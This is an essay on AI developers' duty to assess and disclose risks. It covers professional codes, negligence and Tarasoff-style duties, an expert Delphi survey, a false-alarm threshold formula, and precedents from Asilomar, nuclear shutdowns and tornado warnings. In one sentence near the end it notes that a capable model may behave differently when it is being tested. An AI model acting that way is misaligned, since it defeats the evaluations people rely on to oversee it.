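# AI developers' responsibility to assess and disclose risks, and the costs of excessive concern

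## Why AI developers might have a special duty to warn

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies and people who design, train and release AI systems. The best-known companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can write text, produce computer code or carry out long tasks for a user. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. It tests its models before release, so it is often the first to learn of a danger, and it also earns money from them.

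Ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether this position brings a special responsibility to look for risks and report them. A special responsibility is a duty that falls on someone because of their role, knowledge, control or contribution, beyond what everyone owes. Doctors and engineers have long had such duties. But warnings can also be false alarms, which burden the people who act on them when the danger is absent or much smaller than stated. The opposite failure is a missed warning, when people who know of a real danger report it too late or not at all. A rule that punished only silence would produce a great many alarms, so any account of what developers owe has to address both failures.

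### Four grounds for the duty

Arguments that developers have a special responsibility usually start from one of four facts: developers know things that others do not, they help to cause the harm, they control the system, and they profit from it. All four tend to be true of a frontier developer, so the arguments are easy to confuse, but they support different duties and have different weaknesses.

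In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies based their case for disclosing risks on what the companies know and the public doesn't. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems" and about how well their protective measures work. TIME reported that eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and that six stayed anonymous. If a danger is visible only from inside a company, only insiders can report it, and a duty to disclose it follows fairly directly.

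That duty covers only what a company already knows. It gives the company no reason to look for risks, and perhaps a reason not to, because a firm that runs no tests has nothing to disclose. The argument is also weaker once outsiders learn the same facts, or where publishing a weakness would mainly help attackers. And developers may know less than the argument assumes. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) points out that often no single person fully understands a system's design or can predict its behaviour, and that the effects of a design choice may never become apparent to the people who made it.

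A developer's control over its own models fills part of this gap. It chooses the training data and safeguards, can experiment on unreleased versions, and can withhold a model if the results are bad. Whoever can test a system before release and act on the results is the natural choice to test it. A developer loses this control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, because anyone can then copy or retrain the model. But the developer chose to give up control, so it still had a duty to test the model beforehand. Developers also do not control their rivals' models, so control cannot support a duty to assess the dangers of the whole industry.

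Contributing to a harm supports a duty to prevent and repair it, even if the developer did not know of the danger. That duty is weaker when others also contribute, such as a criminal who misuses the model or a hospital that installs it carelessly. It is a poor excuse for a developer to say that a competitor would have built the same thing anyway, just as a firm that sells faulty brakes is not excused because another firm's brakes are equally faulty. But if the danger would exist regardless, one company's restraint prevents little harm, and warning others may do more good than declining to build the model.

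Profit is probably the weakest ground for a duty to warn. It supports making developers pay for precautions, because whoever takes the gains from a risky activity should not leave the losses to others. But a university laboratory that gives away a dangerous model owes the public at least as much candour as a company that sells one, and a shareholder may profit without knowing about the risks or having any control over them. Profit also makes developers' statements about risk less credible. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

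The case for a special duty is strongest when a developer finds a danger in its own model while testing it before release. The case is much weaker for warnings about AI's general effects on employment or international relations, where economists and governments may know as much as any company.

### What the professional codes require

Professional societies wrote down duties of this kind well before the current models existed. The most specific on AI is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a large international society of computing researchers and professionals. Under the code, a computing professional must "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. Under the same clause, the professional should first assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can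 itself be harmful".

The ACM also says that computing professionals, because they are in a position of trust, have a "special responsibility" to give objective and credible evaluations to employers, users and the public. It adds that developers should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of systems that use machine learning, the technique behind current AI, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. If developers cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Taken literally, this is a strict rule, because few people would claim to predict reliably every risk of a general-purpose model.

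Members of the IEEE, an association of electrical, electronics and computing engineers, agree to be honest and realistic in their estimates and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, goes further when an engineer's judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property. The engineer must then notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

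Both the NSPE and the ACM limit this duty by also requiring confidentiality. An ACM member may disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of law or of the code, but only to appropriate authorities. This rule works only if some authority has the power and expertise to respond. An employee worried about an unreleased AI model has often had no obvious authority to contact, while an engineer worried about a bridge can usually find one.

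Enforcement of professional codes is weak. The ACM's enforcement procedures cover only its members, give its officers wide discretion to decline a complaint, and keep proceedings as confidential as possible. The heaviest sanction is expulsion, and people don't need to be ACM members to build AI. In early 2023 an ACM committee wrote in Communications of the ACM that the society receives 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, of which 2 to 5 fall within its scope and come with enough evidence to investigate. The NSPE notes that its code applies to individual engineers rather than corporations, but in AI, companies decide what to release.

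The codes also may not change anyone's mind. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 ethical scenarios and asked some of them to consider the ACM code first. NC State (2018) reported that reading the code made no significant difference to the answers. Hypothetical scenarios are a limited test, since a code might matter more when developers cite it against a manager than when they read it before a questionnaire. But using a code that way requires a profession behind it, and Mittelstadt argued that AI development is not a profession. It has no licences and no equivalent of the patient whose interests come first, and company employees owe their main duties to shareholders.

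*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposes that national bodies keep registers of AI developers, as medical societies do for doctors, and that everyone registered follow one code. Today, an individual who refuses unethical work can expect to lose the job and be replaced, so the refusal changes nothing. If every developer followed the same code, the employer could not find a replacement. Until something like that exists, speaking up depends on personal courage, which is why the signatories of the 2024 letter concentrated on protection for whistleblowers. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote that legal protections were necessary but that the signatories had missed the larger conversation about AI's ethical and social effects.

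### Negligence, failure to warn and the therapist's duty

Unlike the codes, tort law applies to companies. It lets injured people sue for compensation, most often for negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier developers already owe this duty to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. Following industry custom is not always a defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court found a breach of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped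 a cheap and useful safety test could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks that while practices are changing so fast, it may be better to hold developers to the more lenient standard for doctors and lawyers, who meet it by following an established custom of their field.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the defendant knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell the people exposed to it. This is the legal claim closest to the duty discussed here, but Choi explains that risky conduct alone does not support a negligence claim, so nobody can sue over a concealed danger until it has hurt someone. The threat of damages is also least adequate for the catastrophes that worry people most, because judges sometimes limit liability that looks enormous or indeterminate, and no company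 can pay more than it has. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, many companies' acknowledgement that serious misuse is possible will help claimants show that the misuse was foreseeable. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to say less, which is one reason legislatures have turned to statutes that compel disclosure in advance.

A developer may also fear that someone else, such as a user, will cause harm. The law ordinarily imposes no duty to stop a third person from hurting a stranger, but courts make exceptions for special relationships. The best-known exception concerns therapists and comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. A patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told his doctors at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors alerted the campus police,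 who detained him, found him rational and let him go. He then killed her. The California Supreme Court decided that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's likely victims. The duty arises when a therapist determines, "or should determine", that the patient is seriously dangerous to someone who can reasonably be identified. By Lior's count, 29 US states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and another 17 permit them to break confidence to do so.

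Lior, with a real case in mind, proposes a similar but narrow duty for AI companies. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations. Its staff discussed whether to tell the authorities and decided that the conversations did not meet the company's threshold for doing so, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and then herself.

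The analogy has limits, most of which Lior concedes. Even trained therapists find violence hard to predict. A company with millions of users, many of whom write violent things without meaning them, would report many harmless people. Often there is no named victim. A broad duty could push companies into surveillance, or into not monitoring at all because they think they cannot be liable for what they never saw, though Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. The analogy is weaker still for dangers in the model itself, because a developer who fears that a model could help somebody make a weapon has no particular person to warn. The ruling's phrase "or should determine" does apply well to developers. It extends the therapist's duty to what a competent professional would have found out, and so connects the duty to disclose with the duty to assess.

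### Whom experts hold responsible

Neither the codes nor the courts have settled how responsibility for AI risks should be divided between developers, governments and everyone else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

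The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, scoring seven kinds of actor on each from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (who should take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). The definition did not include profit, the fourth of the usual grounds.

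Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 to 5 on most. "Affected stakeholders", meaning members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, scored only 2 to 3 for responsibility but 4 to 5 for vulnerability. Developers scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues describe this as moral hazard, because the people best placed to prevent the harm would not suffer most of it, and a company that slows down for safety bears the cost alone while society gets the benefit.

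A panel cannot establish a moral duty by voting for it, and the researchers call the disagreements about responsibility largely normative. Because the question combined obligation, capability and causal influence, the scores don't show whether the experts thought developers ought to act or merely that they could. The panel may also lean towards worry, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The result is still useful because agreement was greatest at the extremes of the scale, including on who bears primary responsibility, and the bar for consensus was high. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% exactly on it.

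### Three objections

Some of the panel would have put the responsibility on governments first. "It ultimately falls on them to protect the public", one expert wrote. There is a good argument for this view, since a government can bind all competitors at once, while a company that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful one. A government also has a better claim to decide which risks a country should accept. But regulators depend on developers for much of what they know, so developers still have a duty to disclose even if governments have the duty to regulate. The objection has more force against developers who want to go beyond disclosure and decide for everyone, because a company may owe the public its test results without having any special right to say what the public should do about them.

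Another objection is that too many people contribute to an AI system for any one of them to bear the duty to warn. Large teams in several countries build these systems, often from components that others made, and Mittelstadt observed that faults can rarely be traced to one person or action. Saeri and colleagues call the result an "accountability sink", in which so many people share responsibility that no one holds it. This difficulty is serious for individual engineers but much less serious for companies, because an identifiable group of executives decides to release a model and can ask for the risk assessment first. Saeri and colleagues conclude that primary responsibility should remain with general-purpose developers and governance bodies, while other actors add further layers of defence.

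The hardest objection to answer is that developers are not reliable sources of warnings about their own products. They gain from playing risks down, because public fear can reduce sales and lead to more regulation. They may also gain from playing risks up, since warning that a model is dangerously capable advertises its capability, and strict rules can burden smaller rivals more than the company that proposed them. Critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating risks for these reasons. Because the bias may run in either direction, it is hard for listeners to correct for it.

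However, developers' stake in the outcome is a reason to check what they say and doesn't excuse them from speaking. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers who speak on technical matters for an interested party to first identify that party and reveal any interest of their own. Developers can do the same. They can also publish evidence for others to examine, or give access to an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests models or checks companies' safety claims. Such an evaluation helps only if the evaluator has enough access, which the developer usually controls.

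### Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

Suppose a developer has reason to suspect a danger but is not sure. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let B be the net harm averted by acting if it is real, and C the cost of acting for nothing if it is not. Acting then brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. It pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

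p > C/(B + C).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and timely action against a real danger prevents 20, acting does more good than harm on average when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. At a probability of 10%, acting prevents a net 1.1 units of harm on average, while at 3% it adds about 0.4. When a false alarm and a missed danger are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

If a 5% chance of harm is enough to justify a warning, about nineteen in twenty warnings given at that threshold will be false alarms. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove bad judgment, and a single one is hardly evidence of it. The threshold also depends on the action. Telling a regulator in confidence causes little disruption, so a slight suspicion can justify it, whereas withdrawing a product or halting research causes far more and needs a higher probability. People arguing about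 whether developers "should have warned" often overlook these differences.

B includes only the harm that action would prevent, which is rarely all of it. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as before, and at 12% with cost-effective precautions. On those estimates, B would be somewhat less than half of the expected harm.

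The rule's main weakness is that p is hard to estimate. A danger with no precedent has no past frequency, and informed people's estimates differ enormously. The panel used the researchers' scale, which defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a more demanding definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, and part may come from who was asked, since specialists in earlier research often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. With a threshold of 5%, action is justified under one set of estimates but not the other, and the formula can't be used to choose between them. It can also be made to justify almost anything, because if B is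 set at a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

This kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for testing. With the same costs and a probability of exactly 5%, acting immediately is worth 0.05 units on average, barely more than doing nothing. A perfect test would let the developer act only when the danger was real, which is worth a full unit on average. The test is therefore worth up to 0.95 units, nearly the whole cost of a false alarm. Real tests are imperfect and take time, and the harm may occur before they are finished. Even so, it would be strange to impose a duty to warn without a duty to assess, because developers would have to guess in the situations where testing is most valuable.

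The formula also leaves out how one warning affects the next. A false alarm may make people less willing to heed later warnings. If that loss of trust adds 4 units of harm, the harm from a false alarm rises from 1 to 5, and the threshold for warning rises from about 5% to 20%. Failing to warn also destroys trust, and counting that loss brings the threshold back down. The public can't easily tell from past warnings which developers to believe. A perfectly calibrated developer who issued twenty independent warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, would still have about a 36% chance of being wrong every time.

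A developer who believes a danger has a 5% chance of occurring should report that figure, even if calling the danger likely would make people more willing to act. The threshold concerns when to act and doesn't justify misreporting the probability. The people who hear a warning have their own risks and benefits to weigh. A hospital that relies on a model would lose far more by switching it off than a casual user would, and each needs the true figure to decide well. Overstating or understating the risk takes that decision away from them. The harm from understating it may be harder to notice, because nobody sees the precautions that were never taken.

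The engineering codes forbid both. The NSPE prohibits statements that contain a material misrepresentation of fact or omit a material fact, and the IEEE asks for claims that are "honest and realistic" given the available data. For a developer, this would mean giving a range when the evidence doesn't support a single figure, saying which tests it ran and which it did not, and correcting the estimate when the evidence changes. The NSPE also requires engineers to date their reports to show when the information was current, which suits AI because its risk assessments can become outdated within months.

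## Earlier alarms and what they cost: recombinant DNA, nuclear power and tornado warnings

Biologists, energy ministers and weather forecasters have all acted on uncertain dangers, and enough time has passed to measure some of the resulting harm. The closest precedent for AI is recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, because the scientists who developed the technique also raised the alarm about it. The danger turned out to be far smaller than they feared, but nobody has a good estimate of how much harm that mistake did. Economists have estimated how many people died after governments shut down nuclear reactors, and how casualties change where forecasters often warn of tornadoes that never come.

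### The scientists' pause of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to carry new genes into mammalian cells by attaching them to a monkey virus called SV40. The virus inserts its DNA into the chromosomes of the cells it infects, so any attached gene should go in with it. But SV40 also causes tumours in rodents. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg's student Janet Mertz discussed the plans at a workshop in June 1971, and how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, then telephoned Berg to object. Pollack worried that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and spread cancer from there. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg wrote in a later essay that his group put off the experiments until it could be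 sure there was no risk.

By 1973 other laboratories could cut and join DNA much more easily, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee did not ask scientists to stop putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but wrote that they should not do so lightly.

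The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, and James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon some worthwhile experiments. They said the pause would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading.

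Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest parallel in 1939, when some physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

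The signatories had little to gain from exaggerating the risks, since anyone hoping to make money from recombinant DNA would have wanted the public to think it safe. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

### What the Asilomar meeting decided

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers, journalists and government officials, to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, provided that scientists contained the new organisms and matched the containment as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strictest at first, and scientists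 would adjust them as they learned more.

Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet or a laboratory with restricted access, or biological. Scientists could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and use vectors (the viruses or small rings of DNA that carry a gene into a cell) that could not spread to other hosts. The participants expected these organisms to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They agreed on four levels of containment.

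| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it will be no more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
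| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria and vectors |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes naturally needed only the minimal precautions. Copying fragments of monkey or human DNA in bacteria needed moderate ones, because hidden viruses in that DNA might infect people. The participants agreed that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

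Berg and colleagues admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They were the first to know what they could make, but they pointed out that the scientists who built the molecules did not usually study whether bacteria survive in the wild or infect animals, and would need help from specialists who did. This limits the case for relying on developers' knowledge to assess risks.

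### The 1976 guidelines and their relaxation

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), and assigned each kind of experiment a minimum level of both. A laboratory could often use a weaker strain of bacteria in place of a more elaborate building. Six classes of experiment were prohibited, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. Scientists who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while private companies could do so voluntarily.

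Tests soon gave the NIH reasons to relax its restrictions. In one set of experiments, government scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. This was close to what the 1974 letter had asked everyone to defer, so they worked under the highest level of containment. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. In 1978 the NIH lowered many of the containment levels and exempted some classes of experiment, and by the early 1980s it had removed most of the remaining restrictions. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that most such experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

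The politics went less smoothly. After Asilomar, members of Congress, state legislators and town councils drafted bills to regulate laboratories, and opponents asked courts to ban the research. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the dispute, wrote that "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" passed before scientists and the public had largely made peace.

### Watson against Berg

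Watson had signed the 1974 letter but changed his mind within months. *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (Xconomy, 2015) reports that only Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned at Asilomar that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory. The science blog Evilutionary Biologist (2008) quotes Watson calling Asilomar "the worst week of my life". According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, as the dispute spread to Congress, Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and said scientists should be ashamed of it.

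The alarm of 1974 proved false, and Berg and Singer came to accept that the people who had seen no risk were right about the biology. By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, many of them unimaginable in 1975, without any documented harm to public health. They had also found that DNA moves between species in nature, so the technique was less novel than it had seemed.

Berg and Singer defended the decision anyway. They argued that scientists had not known how cells with foreign genes would behave, that the rules could be loosened as scientists learned more, and that the openness of the process made officials willing to accept guidelines instead of a restrictive national law. The last claim is the hardest to assess. Without the pause, Congress might have learned about the experiments some other way and passed a harsher law. But the scientists' alarm also helped prompt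 the bills in Congress, even though their good conduct later helped defeat them.

Watson's complaint was strongest against what followed the pause. The pause itself lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, which was a small sacrifice for finding out whether a new technique might spread cancer. The strict guidelines lasted years longer, and the political fight took up the time of some of the best people in the field. By 1977, according to Distillations, Berg hardly had time for research. It is hard to say how many useful discoveries this delayed. Medical products did arrive more slowly than scientists had predicted in 1975, but Berg and Singer attributed this to the difficulty of the work.

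Some of the alarm over recombinant DNA also persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that some agencies still regulated a plant with a few precisely known genetic changes more strictly than one with unknown changes from traditional breeding. They blamed scientific illiteracy, though scientists had themselves taught the public in 1974 to regard recombinant DNA as a special danger.

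### Misuse and the public

Berg and Singer wrote that the organisers of Asilomar deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions about engineering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. The summary statement also deals only with accidents and doesn't discuss making a dangerous organism on purpose, although several of the experiments it put off, such as cloning toxin genes, might interest a weapons programme. Physical containment, which protects the public from scientists' carelessness, does very little to prevent deliberate misuse.

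A narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in a few days. But the participants were deciding what risks their neighbours would run, and almost all of those with a say were scientists who wanted to do the research. An essay that the Center for Genetics and Society carried for the fiftieth anniversary argues that such self-regulation wins scientists autonomy in the short run but creates distrust later. The town meetings and court cases of the late 1970s fit that view, but they also fit Watson's, since a public that had never heard of the danger would have had nothing to protest about. The history does show that scientists could not announce a possible catastrophe and then expect to decide among themselves how to handle it.

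### Deaths from closing nuclear power stations

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The government evacuated the surrounding area, and over the following months all of Japan's other reactors shut down, many for years. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, estimates how many people died because electricity prices rose after Japan shut down its nuclear plants. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, in some places by as much as 38%. The economists used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used when it cost more, and how many more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects health. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths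 between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

They cited estimates of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, many among frail people whom officials had moved in a hurry, and 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The count for the cities alone is about the same as the combined toll of the accident and evacuation, so the shutdown looks clearly deadlier only after extrapolation to the whole country. But the shutdown estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The evacuation was also a precaution, so some of its deaths, like those from the shutdown, arguably count as harm caused by precaution.

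This comparison doesn't quite show whether Japan should have kept its reactors running. The people who died in the accident and the evacuation would have died whether or not the other power stations shut down. A fair test would weigh the cold-weather deaths against the chance that the shutdown prevented another accident. Japan had just learned that it had underestimated tsunamis, so a few months of inspections might have been worthwhile even if several years of closure were not. The price effect is also hard to isolate completely, because the government was urging people to save electricity at the same time.

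After Fukushima, the German government immediately closed almost half of the country's reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated which power stations would have run without this decision. They found that coal-fired power and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from deaths due to air pollution. The paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), puts the excess deaths at 1,100 a year. Even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal were far below the cost of the phase-out.

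Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate before publication. The 2022 journal version, which used hourly data on power stations and a machine-learning model, put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution still made up most of it, and they again concluded that a policymaker would have to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the phase-out worthwhile. The wide range shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions, including the monetary value of a life. In the 2019 figures, 1,100 deaths accounted for 70% of the $12 billion cost, or about $7.6 million each, and a lower value would reduce the total accordingly.

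It is also hard to decide how much of the cost to blame on the alarm after Fukushima. Germany had already adopted a phase-out in the early 2000s and had extended its reactors' lives only in 2010, so the 2011 decision was in part a return to the older plan. Replacing nuclear power with something cleaner than coal would also have caused fewer deaths, so the German figures measure the harm of one kind of precaution.

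Both studies do make it hard to assume that precaution is harmless. A reactor accident is a visible event, but nobody can identify which people died from coal smoke because a reactor closed, or which pensioners died because they turned the heating down.

### Do false tornado alarms kill people?

Nuclear accidents are too rare to teach us much about repeated false alarms, but tornado warnings are common. The US National Weather Service issued about 3,500 a year between 1996 and 2004. In 2004, about three in four were false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed in the warned county.

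Tornado warnings take up people's time. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, multiplied the length of each warning by the county's population and got a total of 234 million person-hours a year. Valuing an hour at $12.89 on average, they put the annual cost at $3.02 billion, almost two-thirds of all the tornado costs they counted. They valued the deaths, about 59 a year, at $445 million. The figure for time is surely too high, since it counts everyone in the county and many people carry on as normal during a warning, but even a quarter of it would exceed the figure for deaths. The warnings may still be worthwhile. The death rate from tornadoes was about sixteen times higher in the 1920s, when there were no warnings, although better housing and medicine must explain some of the fall.

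Sutter and Simmons tested whether false alarms also make people ignore the next warning. They matched each of almost 21,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 with the share of false alarms among warnings issued in the same state over the previous 12 months. They then compared casualties, adjusting for differences including the tornado's strength, the time of day, the number of mobile homes in its path and the warning given. They estimated that a one standard deviation increase in the share of false alarms (11.7 percentage points) was associated with 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. If that held across the whole country, about six more people would die each year.

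The same two economists had reported larger effects in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period over which they counted false alarms. In *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, Simmons mentions six definitions, and all gave a statistically significant increase. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. The evidence is also limited, despite the many tornadoes studied, because very few of them killed anyone. Only 347 in the 2010 analysis did, and 41 accounted for half the deaths, so a few unusual storms could greatly affect the results.

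Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, examined whether people behave differently where false alarms are common. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and compared the answers with the warning record of each person's county. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Their impressions of how often false alarms happened were unrelated to the true rate, and the true rate did not predict whether they had taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to have acted.

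This does challenge the economists' explanation, but the two approaches have different weaknesses. The surveys relied on people's memories of what they did. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, which may reflect how few tornadoes those counties get more than the quality of their forecasts. The earlier research that Lim and colleagues review is mixed. In a national survey of 804 people, the true local false-alarm rate predicted people's behaviour but not what they believed the rate to be. Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the weather service. A cry-wolf effect seems likely but modest, and people may respond to a poor record without being able to say how poor it is.

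Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more tornadoes and give people less time. The 2009 paper found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about equal size, so the weather service could not save lives simply by trading one for the other. Better information could reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes. After the weather service installed Doppler radar in the 1990s, forecasters warned of 60% of tornadoes instead of 35%, while the share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 79% to 76%. In 2007 the service also began to warn the area near a storm instead of whole counties. In trials this cut the warned area by 70 to 75% without leaving out people at risk.

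### What carries over to AI

The form of the 1974 letter is probably the most useful precedent for AI developers. The signatories named two types of experiment, admitted that they had little evidence, acknowledged the drawbacks of a pause and set a condition for ending it. A developer could do the same for a particular capability or kind of training. Anthropic has already borrowed the idea of matching precautions to estimated risk. It modelled the safety levels in its 2023 policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

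Concern about AI will be harder to resolve than the alarm over recombinant DNA was. Biologists could put a suspect gene into a weakened bacterium, expose mice to it and observe the effects, and the results still held the next year. AI developers can also test a model before release, but the next model may behave differently, and a capable model may behave differently when it is being tested. Years of safe use would provide much less reassurance about new models than about the ones people had used. AI also lacks a good equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, particularly once a developer has published a model's weights. A pause like the one in 1974 could therefore last much longer than seven months, and the losses from waiting, which economists have tried to model for AI, would grow with it.

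Compliance would also be harder to secure from AI companies, which compete for customers and investors. The biologists of 1974 belonged to a small profession, competed mainly for discoveries and depended heavily on public grants, which an agency could withhold from those who broke its rules.

The reactor closures are a weaker guide to what developers should say, because the companies that built and ran reactors were not the main source of the alarm. Governments closed the reactors under pressure from frightened voters. In Japan, the operator said too little. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could reach more than 15 metres, far above the plant's defences. It did not raise them, and it gave the regulator that figure only days before the disaster. An earlier warning might have led to a higher sea wall or better-protected generators, and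 perhaps prevented both the shutdown and the deaths attributed to excessive caution afterwards.

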